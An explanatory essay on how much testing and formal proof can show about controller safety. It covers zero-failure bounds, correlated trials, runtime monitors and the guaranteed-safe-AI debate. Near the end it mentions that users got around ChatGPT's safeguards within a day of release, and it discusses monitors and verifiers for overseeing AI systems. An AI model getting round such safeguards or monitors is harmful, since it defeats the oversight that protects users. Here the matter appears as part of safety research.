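When random noise keeps disturbing a system, often no controller can rule out a violation. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, therefore train certificates that limit the probability of one. Their certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 at the starting states and is at least β at the unsafe states. Elsewhere outside the goal, it must fall on average as the system moves. As with the gambler's fortune in Saligrama's proof, the probability that V ever rises from 1 to β is at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system has at least a 95% probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe state.

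Two methods can produce V. The whole-region method divides the state space into cells and trains the network until guaranteed bounds show that the conditions hold in every cell. The sampling method draws random states and adjusts the last layer of a trained network until the conditions hold at all of them. A theorem limits the probability ε that a further random state violates any condition. The number of samples it requires depends on the number of weights adjusted, not the number of state variables.

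The table compares the two on a family of noisy linear systems, with a million samples for the sampling method.

| State variables | Cells | Time, whole region | Time, sampling | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 92 seconds | 0.00013 |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 93 seconds | 0.00013 |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.000056 |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 seconds | 0.000056 |
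| 10 | not run | not run | 94 seconds | 0.00013 |

The whole-region method can also train a controller together with its certificate. For a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, this took 23 hours and 167,411 cells.

The sampling results hold with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, and sampling also detects real errors. When Kong and colleagues left the last layer unchanged after ordinary training, at least one sampled state violated a condition in every system they tried.

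But in ten dimensions, an ε of 0.00013 can correspond to a large region. Under the sampling distribution Kong and colleagues used, a cube with that probability can span about 42% of the range of every variable, because 0.42 to the tenth power is less than 0.0002. The conditions could fail throughout such a cube, and the theorem would still be true. Kong and colleagues list a success probability above 99.99% for the ten-variable system, but they state that this figure holds only if the conditions are also satisfied in the region that the samples may have missed.

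Also, ε does not limit how often the system enters the missed region. Kong and colleagues draw their samples at random, but the dynamics determine which states the system visits. If the path from the starting states to the goal runs through the missed region, nearly every run will pass through it.

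## What a record without violations shows

Suppose the engineer has finished tuning the cart and chosen one gain. She runs it 100 times, with the draughts and slightly different starts expected in use, and it never comes within 10 cm of the rail's end. How often could it still crash?

### The bound from zero failures

Let p be the probability that a trial violates the constraint. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record unlikely, so she looks for the value at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

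(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 100 trials, the exact bound is 2.95%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one violation would have been more than 95%.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Time at 30 seconds a trial |
|---|---|---|
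| 5 | 45% | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 50 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.5 days |
| 3 million | one in a million | 2.9 years |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 2,850 years |

The 95% describes the procedure. If she tested many controllers this way, the bound would fall below the true rate for at most 5% of them. The 95% is not the probability that this cart's rate is below 3%. That probability would depend on what she believed before the test.

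However many trials pass without a violation, the bound still allows an average of three violations in the same number of further trials. A single violation in 100 trials raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%.

The formula is useful only if something varies from trial to trial. If the cart moved identically every time at a given gain, one accurately measured trial would show whether that gain is safe. Another 99 would add nothing, and she would learn nothing about other gains from any of them.

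### Which trials are independent

Failures often come in clusters. If the cart's motor overheats, several trials in a row may fail, and an afternoon without failures may only mean that the motor stayed cool. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model this with two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did.

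Suppose the cart fails in 5% of trials overall. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials is 0.6%. If half of all failures are immediately followed by another, the chance rises to 6.8%, and if 90% are, it rises to 56%. In the last case, 100 trials without a failure are very weak evidence against a 5% failure rate.

Reusing test cases has a similar effect. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, checked a mathematical inequality on 128 random geometric shapes, testing each at four settings in a random direction, and found no violations. Treating the 512 results as independent would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the violation rate. But they count only the shapes as independent, which raises the bound to 2.3%.

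Successive trials of one optimisation run are even further from independent repeats. SafeOpt picks each gain from the earlier results, so the trials are different experiments with no common p to estimate. They also share any error in the method's assumptions. If the Lipschitz constant is too small, the trials near the starting gain may all be clean, and the first crash may come only once the estimated safe set has grown past the true one. At 95% confidence, 20 clean trials show only that at least one of them had a risk of 14% or less, and the 21st could be at a gain where the cart is certain to crash.

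To estimate how often a tuning run contains a violation, the engineer has to count whole runs. At 95% confidence, one run without a violation shows only that the rate is at most 95%, however many trials the run has. She would need 59 such runs to get the bound below 5%. The pendulum experiments with PACSBO and its successors included one run per method.

Researchers can get many independent runs in simulation by drawing a new random function for each, but p is then an average over functions. A hundred clean runs on 100 random functions are equally compatible with a 3% risk on every function and with a method that always fails on 3% of functions and never on the rest. The engineer has only one function, and Fiedler and colleagues found that violations were concentrated on a few functions. CoCoRL's 100 clean seeds likewise bound only the average risk over the random problems its developers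 generated.

### The same conditions, system and event

A test covers only the conditions in which it was run. Suppose 1% of real trials happen with dust on the rail, and the cart crashes in half of those. Its true failure rate is then at least 0.5%, even if 10,000 trials on a clean rail gave an upper bound of 0.03%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about programs. An operating system's reliability, for example, differs greatly from one site to another.

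Optimisation can change the conditions drastically because it replaces random cases with selected ones. Khilji and colleagues tested 128 shapes in random directions and found no exceptions to their inequality. When they tested the same shapes in the direction where their theory predicted trouble, 14 produced exceptions.

The system must also stay the same throughout the test. If the engineer changes the controller after a crash, the earlier clean trials were trials of a different controller. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system.

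Restarting the count after each repair is not enough if she stops at the first version that passes. Suppose her repairs have no effect and every version crashes in 14% of trials. Each version has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 trials without a crash, so the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is about 63%. Choosing the best of many candidates causes the same problem. If she tries 100 gains five times each, and all of them crash 40% of the time, about eight will get through all five trials without a crash.

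She also has to define a violation before she sees the results. Suppose the cart comes within 9 cm of the rail's end twice in 100 trials but never touches it. If she then decides that only contact counts, she can report no violations, but she chose the definition because it gave that result. She could test the new definition properly with 100 fresh trials.

### Hidden and apparent violations

An empty log is evidence that no violations occurred only if the monitoring can detect them. If each trial violates the constraint with probability p and the monitoring catches each violation with probability d, the chance of an empty log after n trials is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p becomes about 3/(dn). With 100 trials and a monitor that catches half of all violations, the engineer can exclude only rates above 6%.

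A record can miss about half of the events it is meant to count. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers, and an estimated true rate of 382. Robots' logs can also miss failures. Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp, so a log of gripper positions could miss every cup that the robot failed to pick up.

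Sensor noise can hide violations or create apparent ones. Suppose the cart's position sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the true clearance is 9.5 cm, there is a 31% chance that the sensor reads above 10 cm and hides the violation. The chance of a false alarm is the same when the true clearance is 10.5 cm.

The engineer can miss fewer violations by accepting more false alarms. If she counts every reading below 12 cm as a violation, she misses a real one at most 2.3% of the time, but a trial with an acceptable clearance of 13 cm triggers a false alarm 16% of the time. She shouldn't dismiss individual alarms as noise afterwards, because that changes the definition of a violation. A more accurate second sensor could settle doubtful cases, but she would have to use it on trials without alarms as well, because rechecking only the alarms would not find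 any violations the first sensor missed.

Averaging repeated readings reduces sensor noise, but not the variation in the cart's own behaviour. To predict how often the constraint will fail, she has to separate the two.

### Validation on fresh scenarios

*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into its model. Its example is a simulated vertical farm that grows tomatoes indoors. The controller sets the temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide each day, and the harvest on day 100 must reach 8 kilograms per square metre. The paper allows a 5% risk of falling short.

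The farm runs for 75 days with randomly varied settings, while cameras give noisy estimates of the plants' mass. The method combines these data with a prior distribution over the crop's unknown properties. It then generates *scenarios*, each specifying a possible crop, its current state and all the random disturbances until harvest. It uses 400 scenarios to design a plan for the last 25 days, then tests the plan on 5,000 new scenarios.

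Suppose the plan fails in V of K validation scenarios. The upper bound δ on its failure probability solves

Σᵢ₌₀ⱽ C(K, i)·δⁱ(1 − δ)ᴷ⁻ⁱ = β,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from K, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The left side is the probability of seeing V or fewer failures if the true rate is δ. With V = 0 and β = 0.05, this is the equation that gave 3/n.

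If δ is above 5%, the method designs a more cautious plan and tests it on another 5,000 scenarios. It allows eight attempts and divides a total β of 0.1% equally among them, so the chance of a false pass across all eight is at most 0.1%. At these settings, a plan can fail in up to about 195 of the 5,000 scenarios (3.9%) and still pass.

Using new scenarios for validation also deals with the optimizer's curse. The plan may overfit its 400 design scenarios, but it had no influence on the 5,000 validation scenarios. The bound is valid even if the solver returned a poor plan.

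However, all 5,000 scenarios come from the model. The theorem assumes that the real crop is a draw from the prior and that the sampling algorithm produces independent draws from the updated distribution. If real tomatoes respond to heat in a way the model doesn't allow, every scenario contains the same error, and generating more scenarios wouldn't help. Lefringhausen and colleagues also note that there is no rigorous guarantee of how long the sampling algorithm must run before its draws are usable.

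In a test of the whole procedure on 200 simulated farms, each with a crop drawn from the prior, it certified a plan for 155 farms, and all 155 reached the target. The zero-failure bound applies to this record because the crops were independent draws, the target was fixed, and the plants' true mass was known from the simulator. At 95% confidence, the failure rate among certified plans is therefore at most 1.9% for crops drawn from the prior.

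The test was also hard enough to reveal failures. A planner that ignored the uncertainty in its estimates missed the target on 119 of the 191 farms for which it found a plan. The certified plans cost a median of 24% more than the cheapest plans possible with perfect knowledge.

When the method updated its plan every five days, the extra cost fell to 14%, again with no failures. But both results come from the same 155 farms, so they don't count as 310 independent successes. The guarantee covers each plan separately, not the whole sequence of plans.

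### A cohort fixed in advance

Besides their geometric tests, Khilji and colleagues evaluated three trained controllers on a benchmark in which a simulated robot must reach a goal and incurs a penalty whenever it breaks a safety rule. They tested each controller with two ways of proposing actions, using 256 random seeds to set the starting situations.

The researchers first tried to show that the robot had a probability above one half of reaching the goal before incurring any cost, and failed. After a pilot with 16 seeds, they chose an easier event, in which the robot incurs no cost until it reaches the goal or 500 steps have passed. They fixed the 256 seeds before running them, checked that none had appeared in the earlier work, and left the earlier results out of the calculation. Changing the event was legitimate because they tested it on new seeds and reported the failed first attempt.

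Between 187 and 211 of the 256 runs succeeded, depending on the controller and the way of proposing actions. To get lower bounds that hold for all six combinations at once with 99.9% confidence, they subtracted

√(ln(6/0.001)/(2 × 256)) = 0.13

from each success rate. The resulting bounds on the probability of success run from 60% to 69%. These are far from a hard constraint, but a reader can tell exactly what they mean.

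The easier event makes the result less useful, because a robot that stays clear of every hazard until time runs out also succeeds. Only 59 to 107 runs in each combination reached the goal without a cost. The bounds also apply only to the average over these 256 starting situations. Khilji and colleagues say that the bounds don't extend to other ways of choosing the start.

### Failures too rare to test for

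Some systems must fail far less often than any of these tests could show. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years.

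Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder and harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

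Faster testing helps when a system receives few inputs. If the system gets one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. But a flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli thought it unlikely that one could be tested much faster than it runs in use.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse than these drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

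By 2015 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. That record was compatible with a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers. Crashes are more common than deaths, so fewer than two million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the cars crashed no more often than the reported rate for human drivers.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

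t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a violation, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer would have to watch a billion hours without a violation before the chance of another billion reached 50%.

A method's record on earlier projects gives only modest support. If it has succeeded on all n of them, an observer who started with a uniform prior over its success rate should put the probability of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a tuning rule that worked on five robots, that is 6/7, or about 86%. This assumes that the sixth robot is no harder than the others and that nobody left out any failures.

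In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he adds, they may miss a chance to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. By then, cheap computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment and the program that checks whether each result is correct had become more important.

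Suppose an engineer runs three billion clean simulations, but there is a 0.1% chance that the simulator leaves out a hazard that would cause a crash in one real trial out of 1,000. No matter how many more simulations the engineer runs, the overall probability of a crash in the next real trial is at least one in a million, a thousand times the bound from the first three billion simulations.

### The conservative Bayesian reply

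Assessors usually know more than Littlewood and Strigini's observer. They may know that a design is simple or that similar systems have worked well. But a Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, and few people can honestly supply one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that, with few or no failures in the data, the details people invent to complete a prior can determine the result.

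*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only part of a prior, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. It then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

Suppose the engineer is 80% sure, for reasons other than testing, that her controller never fails, and she wants to show that its failure rate is at most 1%. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 20% just above 1%, where clean trials are least able to rule it out. After n clean trials, her confidence that the rate is at most 1% is

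0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after 156 trials, whereas the zero-failure formula requires 299. For a target of one in a billion, the prior reduces the number of trials she would need from three billion to about 1.6 billion, which is still too many to run.

It helps much more if she asks only about the near future. After 1,000 clean trials, even the most pessimistic prior gives at least a 94% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and a 99.2% chance for the next 100. Under complete ignorance, the chances are 50% and 91%.

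*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", Bishop and colleagues' name for a way to use such predictions. A company first releases a few vehicles for a limited period, so that little is at risk while confidence is low. If they run without failures, that record supports a longer or larger next stage.

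The engineer needs a basis for being 80% confident that the system is perfect, and such confidence is hard to defend for learned systems. Both earlier papers on road testing note that AI systems do fail in operation, and therefore extend the method to records that contain failures.

Self-driving software also changes between stages. The 2026 paper also describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who carry evidence from the old version over to the new one. They assume that the update is an improvement. A new fault in the update would break that assumption, and the old version's clean record could not reveal the fault.

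## What a formal safety proof shows

No realistic amount of testing can show that a controller fails less than once in a billion trials, but a proof can cover infinitely many situations, including those nobody has tried.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. It may always brake. At speed v, it may accelerate only if the distance left is at least

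vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The first two terms are the distance the train could cover before the next decision, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. With A = 0.5 and B = 1 metre per second squared, and T = 1 second, a train travelling at 20 metres per second may accelerate if it has at least 230.4 metres left.

The proof is an induction over decisions. If the train can stop in time at one decision, it can still do so at the next, whether it brakes or accelerates under the rule. So a train that starts with enough room to stop never passes the point. This holds for every such starting position and speed, and for every sequence of permitted choices, whatever the controller's objective. A million journeys without a violation would still leave some speeds and sequences untested.

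A theorem can cover disturbances in the same way. LoSBO's safety proof holds for any measurement errors up to its limit E, even if an adversary picks them.

But the proof is about the equations, so it doesn't guarantee that the real train is safe, just as it didn't for the car on the wet road. If wet leaves reduce the real braking rate to 0.8, a train that accelerates with exactly 230.4 metres left can overshoot by about 53 metres.

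### Where the theorem and the machine part

The constraint itself may be wrong. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) writes that this kind of error, in which programmers build software to the wrong requirements, appears to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

A constraint can also be sensible but too narrow. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets a self-driving car continue only if a laser scanner shows that the lane ahead is clear. A small monitor program checks that the laser points cover the lane densely enough and that none is closer than the car's stopping distance. If both checks pass, no obstacle both taller and wider than the gaps between points can be within that distance. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a tall, thin pole could still fit between the points. The car could therefore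 satisfy the proved property and hit the pole.

Someone with the right requirement in mind can still formalise it wrongly. Rushby thinks this should be an assessor's first worry about a proof. He cites a case in which researchers used software to analyse specifications that people had checked only by eye, and found flaws in most of them. Contradictory assumptions are especially dangerous because any statement can be proved from them, including that the train always stops.

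The code may also differ from what the theorem describes. Users of SafeOpt often replaced the multiplier β used in the proof with 2. Jackson and colleagues verified a slightly revised version of their monitor but ran the earlier version on a model car. They call the two functionally indistinguishable, which is easy to believe because the program is only 32 lines long, but the proof doesn't establish that they are.

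Some claims about infinitely many cases rest on a finite check, as when a learned barrier function's conditions are checked only at the points of a grid. Jackson and colleagues had a computer check their geometric argument for up to 100 laser points. A certificate with more than 100 needs a further check or a general proof.

Rounding is easy to overlook, and a proof that treats positions as real numbers would not reveal the errors it causes. Suppose the train measures its position in millimetres, adding 1 for each pulse from a wheel sensor, and stores the total as a 32-bit floating-point number. This format can't represent 16,777,217, so after about 16.8 kilometres each new total rounds back to 16,777,216. The recorded position stops changing while the train keeps moving, and the controller may go on accelerating past the stopping point. Engineers have to account for rounding error, but they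 can often do so by bounding it and adding a margin. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore too sweeping in saying, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that conclusions about neural networks are irrelevant if they assume real-number arithmetic.

Finally, a safety proof can go out of date when conditions change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars. The paper uses this to show how a test record can go out of date, but a proof based on how people drove last year has the same problem.

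### What a proof checker removes

A computer can check every step of a proof, which removes errors of deduction. Some published safety proofs contain such errors. For example, Lindner and colleagues left out a square in their proof about estimated demonstrations, and a checker would have rejected that step. But a checker takes assumptions as given, so it would have accepted C-MICL's assumption, which can hold only if no infeasible design ever passes. It also can't verify physical facts, such as how well a train brakes.

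The proof checker may contain a bug. Rushby considers this the least worrying problem with a formal proof, and knew of no case where anyone had used a false theorem from a major system. Some checkers depend on a very small core, such as HOL Light's, which is about 400 lines long.

Machine-checked proofs are also becoming much easier to produce. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems could write code together with a proof that it was correct in 82% of tasks in the language Dafny and 27% in Lean. Success at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% within a year. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining doubt will concern their assumptions.

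### Adding the doubt about assumptions

Let V be the event that a violation occurs, and A the event that all the theorem's assumptions are true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of a disaster into two parts:

P(V) = P(V | A)·P(A) + P(V | not A)·P(not A).

The theorem says that P(V | A) is at most δ. Neither P(A) nor P(V | not A) can exceed 1, so

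P(V) ≤ δ + P(not A).

Suppose the engineer with the cart has a theorem with δ = 1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that her Lipschitz constant is too small. If she has no other doubts, her bound on the probability of a violation is 11%. Reducing δ to one in a million lowers the bound only to 10.0001%, and the wider error bands this requires leave her fewer gains to choose from. Halving her doubt about the constant, with δ still at 1%, would lower the bound to 6%.

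This bound is pessimistic because it treats a violation as certain whenever an assumption is false. If a constant that is too small leads to a violation in only 20% of runs, the total is at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. But she would need to know the 20% figure, which depends on how wrong the constant is and which points the search evaluates.

Doubts of 2% about each of five assumptions can add up to 10%. Doubt also accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy that is proved safe in that model for n steps. One should then believe that the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

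The correction matters most for very small risks, as with the three billion clean simulations on a flawed simulator. Ord and colleagues make the same calculation for a reported one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed. That assumption is generous to the report because it is at the low end of an estimate they cite, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

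Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in a risk estimate could mean the true risk is lower. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, so nearly any correction raises it.

### Two kinds of probability

A more serious objection is that the engineer's 1% and 10% are different kinds of probability. The 1% limits how often noise would cause a violation in repeated runs on her cart. The 10% is her degree of belief about a constant that stays the same in every run. The 1% limit applies if the constant is large enough; otherwise, every run might contain a violation. The 11% therefore does not limit how often violations occur on her cart.

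Rushby calls the first kind *aleatory* and the second *epistemic*. To combine them, he calculates the probability of failure for each possible value of the unknown quantities, then averages these probabilities, weighted by the assessor's beliefs about those values. The result is a degree of belief that the system will fail, which the engineer needs to decide whether to go ahead. But a colleague who knows more about the cart may doubt the constant less and reach a different total, so the engineer should report the 1% and the 10% separately as well as the total.

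The sum can also be read as a frequency over a population of carts. If 100 equally careful engineers each tuned a different cart, and ten of them chose constants that were too small, we would expect at most about 11 of the 100 to see a violation.

### Evidence for an assumption

She can reduce her 10% doubt with a test that would probably fail if the constant were too small. Suppose she tries some gains on a test rail with foam at both ends, and a constant that is too small would show up with probability 80%. If nothing shows up, her doubt falls to

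(0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%,

and her overall bound falls from 11% to 3.2%. If the test had only a 5% chance of exposing the error, her doubt would still be 9.5%. She therefore learns more from gains where she expects the clearance to change fastest than from repeating trials at a comfortable one.

Rushby recommends testing formally verified software thoroughly, because testing checks the assumptions behind the proof. He also suggests challenging a formal specification by deriving consequences from it. In the train model, for example, doubling the speed should quadruple the stopping distance. If the checker can't prove this, or can prove something that contradicts it, an equation is probably wrong.

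A second argument for safety helps if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, there is a 1% chance that both are. Two proofs that assume the same braking rate are not independent.

### Checking assumptions while the machine runs

A model's braking rate may be right in the morning and wrong after rain, so Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, check the model during operation. They prove a controller safe in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They then generate two monitors from the proved model.

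The *controller monitor* checks whether the model's rules permit a proposed action. For the train, it would block acceleration if the train were travelling at 20 metres per second with less than 230.4 metres left. The *model monitor* checks whether the last movement agreed with the equations. It would raise an alarm if one second of full braking reduced the train's speed by only 0.8 metres per second.

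Justified Speculative Control (JSC) adds a model monitor and a controller monitor to a system that learns by trial and error. As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the system may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. After a mismatch it may try any action, because the proof no longer shows which are safe. The JSC theorem states that every state reached during learning is safe if the environment always behaves as modelled. It doesn't cover what happens after a mismatch.

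The JSC experiments used a simulation in which one car follows another. They measured how many of 12,848 starting states led to a crash under the trained policy. In the disturbed version, the gap between the cars suddenly shrank by two units with 5% probability, which the model did not account for.

| Training steps | JSC, as modelled | Ordinary learning, as modelled | JSC, disturbed | Ordinary learning, disturbed |
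|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10,644 | 3 | 10,950 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10,462 | 7 | 10,546 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 10,492 | 5 | 10,561 |

The proofs already implied the zero crash counts, so these results mainly test whether the software implements the method correctly. The theorem doesn't cover the disturbed runs, so their low crash counts are only experimental evidence. Fulton and Platzer recorded 3 crashes with a 5% disturbance, 18 with 25% and 41 with 50%. A variant designed to return to situations covered by the model reduced the crashes at 50% to 34.

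Most of the safe policies were not much use. Even after 100,000 training steps, JSC braked so often that it lost the car ahead in runs from 96% of the starting states. It kept a steady distance behind the car in runs from 473 starting states, compared with 72 for ordinary learning.

A model monitor detects a mismatch only after it has happened, which can be too late. If the train begins full braking at 20 metres per second with 200 metres left, it would stop just in time at the assumed rate, but at 0.8 metres per second squared it needs 250 metres. The alarm sounds after a second, when the brakes are already fully on and the driver can do nothing more. If the driver had tested the brakes two kilometres earlier, the same alarm would have left plenty of room. A fallback action is also useless if it relies on the assumption that has just failed.

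A monitor can be much easier to verify than the controller it supervises. In the laser example, the controller and its libraries came to 2,162 lines of code, and Jackson and colleagues needed to verify only the 32-line monitor. They tested the whole system on a model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted a clear lane in the confetti and blocked the car when they made the controller ignore the cables. The proof holds only if the scanner and brakes work.

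Rushby shows how such a pair can reach a very low failure rate. Suppose the controller fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is one chance in 10,000 that the monitor is imperfect. He multiplies these to get one in 100 million. He can do this because whether the monitor is perfect doesn't vary from one situation to the next, so a demand that defeats the controller doesn't make the monitor any more likely to be flawed. One can't do the same with the failure rates of two ordinary controllers, because a difficult situation may defeat both. The assessor's two estimates may still share an error, for example if both rest on the same mistaken idea of what is dangerous.

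### Learning a bound without losing the proof

JSC needs an accurate model from the start. Feng and colleagues extend the approach to systems that learn part of the model as they run. In one example, the train travels on a track whose slope is unknown. Let f(x) be the acceleration that the slope adds at position x. The designer assumes that f never exceeds F, that it changes by at most k per metre, and that measurements of f have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

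From n measurements ωᵢ taken at positions xᵢ, the system can infer with probability at least 1 − ε that

f(x) ≤ average of (ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σz/√n,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The term with k allows for changes in the slope since each measurement, and the last term allows for noise.

Suppose F = 0.4, k = 0.0002, σ = 0.05 and ε is one in ten million, so that z = 5.2. With no measurements, the guaranteed braking rate of a train at 20 metres per second with B = 1 is only 0.6, so its guaranteed stopping distance is 333 metres. One reading of 0.10 from 100 metres back doesn't help, because the resulting bound on f exceeds F after allowing for further changes while the train brakes. With 25 such readings, the bound on f at the current position falls to 0.17 and the guaranteed stopping distance to 263 metres.

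Each bound has some probability of failing, and these probabilities must add up to no more than a set total. A total of one in a million allows ten bounds of this kind. The system must also choose which measurements to average without using their values. Otherwise it could keep only the readings that made the track look flat, and the stated probability would be wrong. It also may not reuse a measurement in a later decision, because earlier readings influence where the train goes next.

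The user has to prove that the controller's rules keep the train safe under any valid bounds, that at least one action is always available, and that each rule for inferring a bound is sound. Feng and colleagues illustrate the framework with four case studies. The proofs assume that the values of k and σ are correct. If σ is really 0.1, the chance that noise exceeds the margin in the example is about one in 200, instead of one in ten million. If the sensor always reads 0.1 too low, more readings don't help. An operator could detect some of these errors by comparing the sensor's readings with a surveyed section of track.

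Feng and colleagues criticise methods based on Gaussian processes because users can't easily validate the assumptions behind the guarantees. Their own assumptions are easier to check because a railway can survey its slopes but can't measure an RKHS norm directly.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring quantitative safety guarantees for powerful AI systems. Their scheme has three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They argue that testing can't replace these guarantees, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation. Worden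 (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues similarly that a large neural network needs a provably safe guardrail, because nobody can reliably extrapolate from a limited number of test cases.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbol systems, not the physical world. Engineers for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the landing software. But they had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

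He expects the most concerning AI threats to be much harder to model than a landing. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world.

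Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also want the model to include its own uncertainty. This helps with known doubts, but as Ord and colleagues note, no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed, so the calculation always leaves out some of P(not A).

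A longer reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a model must be sound but need not be precise. For example, a model can be right that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. One could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

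That is a good answer to the demand for a whole-body simulation, but the check covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, which is to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool. A sequence that passes the virus check could still be dangerous if inserted this way, much as the thin pole passed the laser check.

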